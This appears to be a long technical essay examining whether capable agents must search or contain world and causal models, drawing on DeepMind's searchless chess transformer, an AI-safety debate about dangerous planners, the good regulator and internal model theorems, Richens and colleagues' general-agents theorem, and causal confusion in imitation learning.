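The transformer computes a value for a new position from whatever regularities it learned, which makes it more like Chapman's circuit than Block's list. It did not simply look up the puzzle positions, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appear in its training data. That data also had about 57 labelled moves for every weight, so the network could hardly have stored each one separately.

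The program is an approximate universal plan for chess by Ginsberg's definition, and it plays far better than his argument suggested such a plan could. But Ginsberg was right that such a plan would be hard to improve by thinking longer. The transformer does the same amount of computation for an easy move as for a hard one. Search added 478 rating points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. The largest transformer is rated 412 points below its teacher, so it would score only about 9% in games against that teacher. Ruoss and colleagues warn that comparisons between the programs are rough because their training and inputs differ.

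Some of the failures occur because the network receives the current position but not the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which leads to a draw. The programmers had to add a check for this. Other failures come from the labels, which give all of Stockfish's forced wins a 100% chance, whether they take three moves or five, so the network isn't trained to pick the shorter one. In a completely winning position it may switch between winning plans, and sometimes it fails to win at all. For games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked more than 99% certain to win. The rating of 2895 thus includes a little search, though only in games that the network had nearly won.

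Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons it was lower than against people: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

They conclude that a large transformer can learn a good but imperfect approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation, and that it is unclear whether a larger one would close the gap. They report that a later transformer adapted to chess, the Leela team's ChessFormer, plays better than their network at a similar size and with less computation.

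### Where the forecasting went

Stockfish did the forecasting in advance, using the rules of chess to look ahead. It searched for 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion moves, about 24 years of computing time in total. Each label reduces one search to a single number. Leela's and AlphaZero's networks also learned from search. Even GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that solved 66.5% of the puzzles, presumably learned chess from records of games by players who had looked ahead.

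The experiment therefore shows that a program can replace most of its forecasting during play with training on forecasts that another program made earlier, but not that anyone could have reached this level of play with no forecasting at any stage. Unlike Block's chess player, the transformer does more than echo, since it gives good answers in positions that Stockfish never labelled. But Ruoss and colleagues note that their method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to do much better than that teacher.

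A new problem has no such teacher. AlphaZero partly avoids this difficulty because its search, guided by its current network, plays better than the network alone and so can serve as the teacher. The network improves by imitating the search, and the better network then improves the search. But AlphaZero's search needs the exact rules of the game, and nobody has exact rules for running a company or curing a disease.

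The transformer may also forecast internally. Ruoss and colleagues point out that successive layers could carry out successive steps of a search. Among networks with the same number of weights, those with 4 layers solved 40.5% of a smaller set of puzzles and those with 8 layers solved 79.5%, but going from 16 to 32 layers brought no improvement. These results are consistent with either a short internal search or pattern recognition that needs several stages. Researchers have since found signs of look-ahead inside a different chess network.

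### Heuristics, search and new goals

AI safety researchers also disagree about forecasting. In online conversations in late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that some tasks are inherently searches for actions with particular effects. Designing a scientific experiment, for example, means looking for a set-up whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Rohin Shah summarised part of Yudkowsky's position as saying that long lists of shallow rules of thumb are unlikely to be enough for plans with a large effect on the world. Yudkowsky also expected the abilities behind such plans to carry over to dangerous tasks, much as a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones.

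Richard Ngo defended possibilities in between. Ngo argued that because human brains evolved for survival, not science, a machine might surpass people at science while being less inclined to pursue goals in the world. Ngo also thought a system could have a limited ability to reason about the effects of its actions. A system trained only on experiments lasting hours or days might analyse data very well but lose track of what it was doing after a week. Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with large effects require reasoning about consequences, but expected heuristics to become less shallow gradually, while Yudkowsky seemed to expect a sharper change.

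These views lead to different predictions. If a system has only shallow heuristics, it should do well on familiar examples and fail on ones slightly outside its training data. If Shah is right, the range of problems systems can handle should widen steadily as they improve. The chess results look gradual, since the tournament rating rose from 2025 to 2259 and then 2299 as the network grew. But they are only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had allowed that a system combining a vast store of shallow patterns with deep search might prove a famous mathematical conjecture. Chess, like mathematics, is a closed world with fixed rules and nearly unlimited practice.

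*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online post that paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, argues more broadly that most plans that would succeed at something hard, such as curing cancer, involve reasoning from consequences and acquiring resources. Anyone who searches for a working plan will therefore tend to find one of these. In a comment on the post, a participant in the earlier dispute, evidently Ngo, replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument's wording fits all of these tasks equally well, but the argument clearly fails for chess. The commenter concluded that it doesn't explain why some tasks require a dangerous planner and others don't.

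Another commenter answered that chess programs do search and evaluate consequences. The DeepMind transformer weakens that answer because it beats strong human players with almost no search during play, although it had to learn from a program that does search. The same commenter guessed that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world, so a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis but not start a billion-dollar company. Someone replied that this does not explain why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or twice it.

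Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) gives a separate reason to expect search. Wentworth argues that training on varied tasks will favour a general-purpose search method because one fairly simple procedure serves many purposes. Such a method can take new goals and break them into smaller ones. For example, a route-finding program can take any starting point and destination on a map. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route through Sacramento, then use the same method to find a way to Sacramento. Wentworth expects a general-purpose search to sketch a rough solution and treat the gaps as new problems, rather than try every action in turn.

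A network may still solve many problems with a collection of heuristics, using search only where they fail. It may also be hard to tell whether a network is using heuristics or search. *Searching for Search*, an online essay, observes that researchers have little idea what kinds of algorithm to expect in neural networks, and that the range of possible search methods is much wider than the usual examples suggest.

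Wentworth's argument predicts little about the chess transformer, which was trained for only one goal, but it suggests where such a network should fail. In the chess variant "King of the Hill", a player can also win by moving the king to the centre of the board. A search program could look for such wins as soon as someone changed its winning condition, though it would play better with a new evaluation as well. The transformer's values would be wrong in many positions, and correcting them would take new labels and more training. Stored answers should therefore become less adequate the more goals an agent has to serve. A theorem about agents that can pursue many goals makes part of this idea precise.

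## What broad competence implies about a world model

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that controlling a complex system well requires a model of that system, whether the system is the traffic around an airport or something else. They hoped the proof would be the basis for a "theoretical neurology", because a brain also regulates its surroundings to survive. The theorem has been influential, but it proves much less than the paper's title suggests.

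### The good regulator theorem

A regulator takes an action in each state of the system, and the state and action together produce an outcome. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy. Entropy rises as outcomes become harder to predict and is zero if the outcome is always the same, so a room that is always freezing counts as perfectly regulated.

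Suppose in one state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If A occurs 60% of the time overall and B 40%, the entropy of the outcomes is 0.97 bits. Taking the first action more often, so that A occurs 70% of the time, would lower it to 0.88. So a regulator with the lowest possible entropy never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. It may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby treat this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. Its action is then a function of the system's state, and they call this function a model.

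A constant function meets this definition. If a heater has a built-in setting that keeps a room at 20°C in any weather, a regulator that always leaves it on is as simple and successful as possible, so it counts as a model of the weather. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so even a regulator that copies this state to its output would count.

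Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding four conditions under which a regulator has to keep a model. It must make the best possible decisions. It must receive information in at least two stages, so that it has to remember what came earlier. It must store as little as it can. And the problem it faces must depend on the later information, with enough possible problems that, for any two different beliefs about the system, at least one problem has a different best answer.

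Betting on the weather shows why the last condition matters. A gambler reads a forecast in the morning and has to bet on rain in the evening. If the odds are always even, the gambler only needs to remember whether rain is more likely than not. If the odds could be anything, the gambler has to remember the probability itself, because 60% and 70% call for different bets at some odds. Wentworth proved that under the four conditions the memory must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's state, given the earlier information. This distribution is a world model only if the "state" includes how the system responds to actions.

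Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life research has produced many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. They show that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having a model, but this leaves open whether the regulator actually contains one.

### A controller that matches its disturbance

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a more exact result from control engineering, the internal model principle. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes it as a formal version, for linear control, of the idea that regulation requires a model.

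Suppose an open window cools a room by 6 degrees, and a heater at setting u warms it by u degrees. The error from the target temperature is e = u − 6. A controller that always sets the heater to half the current shortfall will leave the room 4 degrees too cold, because the heater adds 2 degrees while the window removes 6. It can't hold the room at the target, because it would turn the heater off if the error disappeared.

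An integrator instead keeps a running setting and corrects it at each step:

u ← u − 0.5e

Starting from 0, the setting goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and on towards 6, while the error shrinks from −6 to −3, −1.5, −0.75 and on towards 0. Once the error is gone, the setting stays at 6, which exactly cancels the effect of the window. Under the principle, any controller that removes such an error completely, and keeps doing so when the system's properties change slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The copy is a number that stays the same by itself if the disturbance is constant, or an oscillator with the same frequency if the disturbance rises and falls in a regular wave.

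The integrator models the disturbance but not the effects of its own actions. If someone replaced the heater with one two or three times as strong, the same rule would still bring the error to zero. The rule requires only that a higher setting makes the room warmer, and not by too much. The integrator also makes no forecast, and it can't respond until there is an error, which is why Conant and Ashby considered such control inferior. A cow produces more heat if its blood cools, but cold on its skin usually triggers this response before its blood temperature falls.

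### What one optimal policy reveals

A good policy for a single task does reveal something about the environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much. They imagine an observer who knows the reward in each state but nothing about the transition function, and who regards every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is best. In an environment with n states and m actions, this provides exactly

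n log₂ m bits

of information. For 5 states and 2 actions, that is 5 bits.

The proof relies on a symmetry. With 2 actions available in each of 5 states, there are 2^5 = 32 possible policies. If one of these is best in an environment, swapping the effects of the two actions in some of the states gives an equally likely environment in which a different policy is best. Each policy is therefore best in the same share of environments, so learning which one is best narrows the possibilities by a factor of 32. Ties are too rare to affect the result. The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, whether the agent maximises a discounted sum, a total over a fixed time or a long-run average.

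The policy in this example provides five bits, one yes-or-no answer for each of the five states. Five bits are far too few to specify a world model, because the transition function has 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 independent probabilities. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits, and the transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities.

A constant policy provides as many bits as any other. "Always take action 1" is informative because it would be best in only one environment in 32. But a program with this policy may be a single line long, so the information lies in the fact that training or a designer chose it from the possible programs. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about what form a model inside the agent would take.

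### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent's policy reveals more if the agent can pursue many goals, just as a gambler's bets reveal more if he faces many different odds instead of always betting at even odds. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that the policy of a sufficiently competent and general agent determines the whole transition function to within a bounded error.

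The result applies to environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change, where it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent must see the full state and always take the same action given the same history and goal. The result holds regardless of how the agent was trained or what is inside it.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action in one of them, now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals chain these in a fixed order, and a goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the chain. A goal can also offer a choice between chains. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

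For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

### Finding a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose that going left at S takes a mouse to room L with an unknown probability p, and that the mouse can always find its way back to S. An experimenter gives it the following goal, where "success" means that going left at S led to L:

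- either go left as the opening move, and then have at most k successes in 100 tries;
- or go right as the opening move, and then have more than k successes in 100 tries.

The opening move commits the mouse to one of the two alternatives, so it works like a bet. The best possible chance of winning each bet follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in 100 independent tries. If p is 0.7, these chances are as follows.

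| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.021 | 0.979 | more than k |
| 69 | 0.451 | 0.549 | more than k |
| 70 | 0.538 | 0.462 | at most k |
| 80 | 0.991 | 0.009 | at most k |

The experimenter repeats the question with different values of k and looks only at the agent's first move. A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 70. Richens and colleagues subtract one half from this value and divide by the number of tries, so the estimate is 69.5/100 = 0.695. A search that halves the range each time finds the switch in about seven questions. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and possible next state recovers the entire transition function.

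An imperfect agent can take the worse bet when the two chances of success are close. If δ is 0.1, it still has to switch at exactly 70 in this example, because at both 69 and 70 the worse bet is more than 10% less likely to succeed. Even if δ is 0.5, it has to switch between 68 and 72. An agent that bet wrongly at k = 60 would succeed about 2% of the time when 98% was possible.

### How accurate the model has to be

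Richens and colleagues proved a general limit on the error. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the depth of the goal, not the number of tries. Each try adds two sub-goals (returning to S to go left, then getting the required result), and the opening move adds one more. So a depth of 51 means 25 tries, and a depth of 5,001 means 2,500.

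| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Largest error at n = 51 | Largest error at n = 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.0105 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.0316 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |

Making the estimate ten times as accurate requires a hundred times the depth. The second row describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but at a large enough depth, even its choices determine the probability closely. The formula is also conservative. With 100 tries, P = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, it allows an error of about 0.065, although the switch in the example could move by only about two.

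The third row matters for safety. At depth 51, the permitted error for a one-in-a-thousand event is almost seven times the event's probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Agents with limited horizons or some failures need only learn the more common transitions, as Richens and colleagues point out, so they could leave out rare accidents.

The word "depth" also suggests more foresight than these goals require. They have no time limit, so between tries the mouse can wander at random until it returns to S. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* observes that only the opening move requires any knowledge. A goal of depth 5,001 requires a good estimate of one probability, but not a plan with 5,001 different steps. Harwood and colleagues call this class of goals unnatural, which is partly why they studied ordinary rewards instead.

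### Goals for the next step only

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for agents whose goals have a depth of 1, and Richens and colleagues proved separately that these agents really do differ from agents with deeper goals. Even if an agent makes the best choice for every goal of the form "be in one of these states immediately after the next action", its policy implies no limit on any transition probability.

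If such a mouse goes left when it wants to be in L at the next step, its policy is optimal whether left leads to L with probability 0.9 and right with 0.2, or both lead there with probability 0.01. An agent can thus be perfect at immediate goals without a world model. Its policy still shows that left is at least as likely as right to lead to L. Immediate goals only require the agent to rank its actions correctly, while longer goals also require it to know how much more likely one action is to succeed than another.

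### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. The researchers then tested the agents with a simpler version of the procedure, using bets between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

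| Training steps | Maximum depth 10 | Maximum depth 50 | Maximum depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Asking deeper questions soon stopped helping, presumably because the agents were limited by their own knowledge. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked, and the average error was lower for agents that could handle deeper goals, falling at about the rate the formula would suggest.

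However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition function from experience and planned with it, and the procedure used only the resulting choices. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that designers built into an agent, but not that an agent trained without a model acquires one.

### Weaker assumptions

Several later papers removed assumptions from the theorem. Nayebi allows agents that act partly at random, and requires them to do well only on average over the test goals, not on every one. The argument starts from how much success an agent loses by choosing the worse of two alternatives. If one has an 80% chance of success and the other 20%, choosing the worse one loses three quarters of the attainable success. An agent that falls only 5% short of the attainable success must therefore choose wrongly less than 7% of the time. When the two chances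 are nearly equal, the agent's choices reveal little, because a wrong choice barely reduces its success.

Nayebi's estimate adds up how often the agent bets on "more than k" across all values of k, so it doesn't need a single sharp switch. But its guarantee is weaker. It limits only the average error over all transitions, so an agent could be badly wrong about a few. More tries also no longer reduce the permitted error to zero. If an agent falls 5% short on average, the formula permits an average error of about 0.05 however many tries the goals involve.

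*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, also covers random policies but requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chose its opening move by tossing a coin would always get at least half of the best possible success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to master. The original "at most k" alternative lists every order in which the successes and failures could come, but Cifuentes needs only two chains per goal, such as 10 successes in a row or 3 failures in a row.

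For p = 0.7, the chance of 10 successes in a row is 0.7^10 = 0.028. The chance of 2 failures in a row is 0.09, and of 3 it is 0.027. A perfect agent would choose 2 failures over 10 successes, but 10 successes over 3 failures. These two choices show that p lies between about 0.698 and 0.755. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

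Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that can't see the full state. Even if every state looks identical to a competent agent, the transition probabilities between states can be deduced from its policy, because the experimenter still phrases the goals in terms of the real states. The agent can achieve a goal by wandering at random, without noticing that it has done so, but it needs the right probabilities to choose its opening bet. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same wouldn't need to know anything. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, since wandering at random would then no longer be optimal.

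Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead aim to recover a model of what the agent will observe. They assume the environment can restart, so an experimenter can recreate a history and question the agent about the same situation repeatedly. Accepting situations close to the intended one, rather than requiring an exact match, adds a small error but greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

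### What an agent has to remember

An agent that sees only part of its situation must get some of the information it needs from memory. Nayebi proved that if two histories lead to clearly different predictions about the results of future actions, an agent that bets well on those results must remember the two histories differently. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for agents that face several versions of an environment without being told which one they are in. If two versions call for different actions in the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that place with a different memory in each.

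Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent is given the target arm, but in one version of the world the "up" and "down" actions have swapped effects. The agent can find out which version it is in only by trying one of these actions. The researchers trained several agents, then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the version from an agent's network activations. They trained another small network, the decoder, to predict the agent's next position at the fork from its memory and action. The baseline in the table always guesses the most common next position.

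| Agent | Success | Probe accuracy on return to the fork | Decoder error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Last three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent network, sees states and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, but told the version | 100% | – | 0% | 50% |

A recurrent network carries some of its activations from one step to the next. On a first visit to the fork, none of the tested agents' activations revealed the version, as expected, since the agents had no evidence yet. The agent with no memory did worse than the 50% it would have got by always committing to an arm, because it often wavered at the fork until time ran out.

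Success and decodability were not closely related. Among the agents with memory, the one that remembered three steps succeeded most often, but the decoder predicted its next position least accurately. With only eight training runs per agent, such differences may be due to chance. The tests also show only that the information was decodable, not whether the agents used it, because Yamin and colleagues did not change an agent's memory to see whether its choice of arm would change.

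ForkWorld requires the agent to remember only whether the controls have been swapped. Yamin and colleagues use a second theorem to get from such a memory to a world model. It assumes that the memory is good enough to predict the value of each action for a set of special goals. These values are in effect predictions about the next state, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion.

### Whether there is a path without a model

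Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right in the sense that someone could calculate the transition function from the policy of any program that meets their standard of competence, however its designers trained it. But the theorem does not show that model-free training cannot produce such a program. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from capable model-free agents so that people could check the agents' plans.

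The theorem also doesn't show that the program stores the model in a form it can use. A program could choose its opening move from a long list of goals, going right for k = 0 to 69 and left from k = 70. Anyone who understands the goals can work out from this list that p is about 0.7 and use that to plan. But the number 0.7 appears nowhere in the program, and no part of it computes where going left would lead, so the list wouldn't help it with a new kind of goal, such as reaching L before a bell rings.

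Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof depends only on which action follows from each history and goal, so it holds equally for a program that plans and one that looks up each action in a giant list. The program must contain information about consequences, but it need not compute a forecast while acting.

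I still think the size of the program gives us good reason to expect something more useful than a list. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Storing an answer for each of 100 values of k would take 200,000 entries, whereas 2,000 probabilities and a rule for comparing chances would produce the same answers. Even a program that stored only the switching points would in effect be storing the probabilities. A small program that meets the standard is therefore likely to contain something close to a usable model. But this argument depends on a limit on the program's size, which isn't part of the theorem, and it doesn't imply that the program forecasts when it pursues other goals.

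Many real situations also fall outside the theorem's assumptions. A captured chess piece does not return during the game, and a robot that falls off a cliff can't go back and try again. DeepMind's chess transformer serves only one goal, so the theorem does not apply to it. Useful tasks rarely test every action in every state, and Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An agent could be very good at the tasks people care about and still have a patchy model, like the networks that learned to swing up a pole.

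This also limits Richens and colleagues' further conclusion that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. The conclusion follows for an agent whose competence extends to the test goals, but an agent with a narrower range might not need such an accurate model. The questioning procedure can also miss a model that the agent does have. An agent that understood its environment but planned badly would place bad bets, and methods that look inside it might find knowledge that can't be inferred from its choices.

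If an agent plans well with a mistaken model, the same questions recover that mistaken model, which could help someone predict what the agent will do. But even a perfect transition function does not always show which of two things that change together influences the other, and an agent may need to know this to cope with changes to the environment itself.

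## What adapting to changed conditions implies about causal knowledge

A program can predict very well without a model of cause and effect, as long as conditions stay the same. When conditions change, the lack of a causal model can lead to wrong predictions, and sometimes the program changes the conditions itself just by starting to act.

### A driver that brakes when the brake light is on

Behavioural cloning trains a program to imitate an expert by learning to predict the expert's actions from recordings of what the expert saw and did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving program whose view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The program may learn to brake when the light is on. An identical program with the dashboard masked has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and only this second program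 can drive, although both predict the recorded driver's actions well.

The wrong rule can match a recording of the driver closely. Suppose the recording has 6,000 frames, the driver brakes 20 times for 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A program that brakes exactly when the light is on errs in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it. That makes 40 errors, so it matches the driver in 99.3% of frames. When the program drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

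In Pearl's notation, the program learned P(brake | light on) but needed P(brake | do(light on)). If someone had switched the light on by hand, the driver would have ignored it.

The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also ran experiments with imitators trained on two control tasks, MountainCar and a simulated hopping robot, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task, one imitator received the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. The other received random noise instead in the control tasks, and the ordinary screen in the Atari games. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

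Imitators with and without the extra input both predicted the expert almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. With enough demonstrations, those without it approached the expert's score. Those with it needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the imitator given the number predicted the expert's moves better than the one without it, but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A program that saw the car's past path predicted the recorded driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when driving, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied a lot between runs. Ordinary overfitting would have made its predictions on unseen recordings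 worse, but they were better.

De Haan and colleagues propose experimentation as a remedy. With n input variables, there are 2^n possible sets of causes of the expert's action. They train one network with randomly chosen inputs masked, so that it can act on any of these sets. They then run it in the environment with different sets to find which earn the most reward. In MountainCar and the hopping task, a few tens of attempts were enough to find the right set. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number. It works much less well when the inputs mix several variables, as raw pixels do.

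*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these test environments were simplified, with the misleading variable added on purpose. Its own method deals with the common case in which an imitator copies the previous action. The method needs only recordings, not experiments, because its designers already know which variable is misleading. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead choose the state in which each run starts and use the results to decide which inputs to mask. They proved that, under certain assumptions, this never masks a true cause of the expert's actions.

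### A decision drawn as a causal graph

If causal confusion makes a program fail when conditions change, a program that never fails in this way might have to know the causes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

In an invented example, a courier has to choose between main road A and back road B before seeing the traffic. If the main road is clear, A is worth 0.8 more than B. If it is jammed, B is worth 0.2 more than A. Football matches make jams more likely.

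Richens and Everitt draw such a problem as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here one arrow runs from "match" to "jam", another from "jam" to the payoff, and a third from the courier's choice to the payoff. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. The graph and the tables together make up the causal model. The experimenter knows the variables and the payoffs, but not the arrow between "match" and "jam" or any of the probabilities.

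The experimenter then shifts the conditions by intervening on the variables. A shift can fix a variable's value, for example by scheduling a match or blocking the main road. It can also change the value by a rule, such as swapping "yes" and "no", provided the rule ignores the other variables. A shift like "hold matches only when the roads are clear" isn't allowed, because it assumes that matches don't cause jams. The experimenter can also mix shifts, for example by scheduling a match with probability 0.4 and otherwise blocking the road.

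The experimenter tells the agent which shift or mixture applies, and the agent chooses without further training. The agent's regret is the best possible expected payoff minus its own expected payoff. The theorem assumes that this regret is at most δ under every shift and mixture.

### Reading a probability from the switching point

The courier's choices reveal how matches affect traffic. If the main road is blocked, B is better by 0.2, which the experimenter knows from the payoffs. If there is a match, A is better by some unknown margin m. The experimenter mixes the two shifts, giving the match a weight of q and the blocked road a weight of 1 − q, and gradually raises q from 0. The courier starts by choosing B and at some point switches to A. At that point the two roads are equally good:

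q × m = (1 − q) × 0.2

If the courier switches at q = 0.4, then 0.4m = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so m is 0.3.

The margin then determines p, the probability that the main road is clear on a match day. A's average advantage is 0.8p − 0.2(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.2, so a margin of 0.3 means that the main road is clear on half of match days. The same procedure works for other shifts.

| Shift mixed with the blocked road | Courier switches at | Advantage of A | Chance the main road is clear |
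|---|---|---|---|
| Match scheduled | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Match cancelled | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Matches left alone | 0.286 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The first two rows differ, so matches must affect traffic. If matches and jams only tended to coincide, scheduling or cancelling a match would make no difference to the courier. The third row shows that matches take place on a third of days, since only that proportion gives an average of 0.7. In larger problems, the procedure starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works back through their causes.

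The experimenter learns less from an agent that makes mistakes. If δ is 0.03, the courier may choose the worse road whenever the difference is at most 0.03, and so may switch anywhere between 0.34 and 0.46 in the first row. The chance of a clear road then lies between 0.43 and 0.59 on match days and between 0.70 and 0.94 on other days. These ranges don't overlap, so the experimenter can still tell that matches matter. If δ is 0.1, the ranges widen to 0.33 to 1 and 0.53 to 1, and the experimenter can no longer tell whether matches matter.

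Richens and Everitt proved this in general. If the agent is perfect, its policies determine the whole causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including variables that neither the agent nor the experimenter observes. If it is nearly perfect, the error in each probability grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Exceptions require finely tuned conditions. For example, if something made the journey time more variable without changing the average payoff, the agent's choices would never depend on it.

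They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to keep regret low under these shifts. An agent with such a model could use it for any other goal that depends on the same variables. So in principle, an agent that learns to adapt for one goal learns what it needs for all of them.

### Decisions that change the situation

Richens and Everitt assume that the decision affects the payoff but none of the other variables. This assumption is reasonable for one courier, whose van won't cause a traffic jam, but not for a company that sends out thousands of vans. It also excludes most reinforcement learning, where actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expected that it could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of the result without it.

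An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the example of a program that controls a sprinkler. The program knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. It receives a reward if the grass is wet and a penalty for using water. Its decision affects the reward partly by wetting the grass.

The method again relies on switching points. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns 1 if its choice matches a hidden variable and 0 otherwise. The experimenter mixes a shift under which the hidden variable is probably 0 with one that sets it to 1. The agent switches its choice when the first shift has a weight of 5/7, which implies that the hidden variable has a 0.7 probability of being 0 under that shift.

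The workshop version still assumes a perfect agent that knows the shift. It also assumes that the experimenter already knows which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. So the method recovers how the rest of the environment works, but not the immediate effects of the agent's own actions. The number of tests can also grow exponentially with the number of variables.

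### What stays out of reach

The theorem on goals by Richens and colleagues covers those immediate effects but has a different limitation. It concerns an agent with many goals in an environment that never changes, and it recovers only the probability of each next state. Suppose each day's state records whether there was a match and whether the main road was jammed, and the courier's actions affect neither. With the numbers above, the probabilities for the next day are 0.167 for a match and a jam, 0.167 for a match and no jam, 0.133 for a jam and no match, and 0.533 for neither.

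These figures fit a world in which matches cause jams. They fit a second world, in which jams cause matches, equally well if there is a match on 56% of jammed days and 24% of clear ones. Only an intervention would produce different results in the two worlds. Blocking the main road would make a match more likely in the second world but would not affect matches in the first. An agent whose own actions can't set either variable never needs to know which world it is in, however many goals it has. Nayebi makes the same point about variables that belong to one time step. Ceriscioli and Mohan's method can tell the worlds apart because their agent also has to adapt when someone else sets the variables.

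Nayebi shows that the effects of actions can be recovered from an agent that does well on average, as long as choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside. Counterfactuals generally cannot be recovered, even from a perfect agent, because the same probabilities can fit different answers about what would have happened otherwise, as with the mouse that slipped on the icy floor. An agent needs only the probabilities to choose its next action, so its choices do not show which answer is right. If every action has only one possible outcome, counterfactuals can be recovered too, because the transition function also gives the result of the action not taken.

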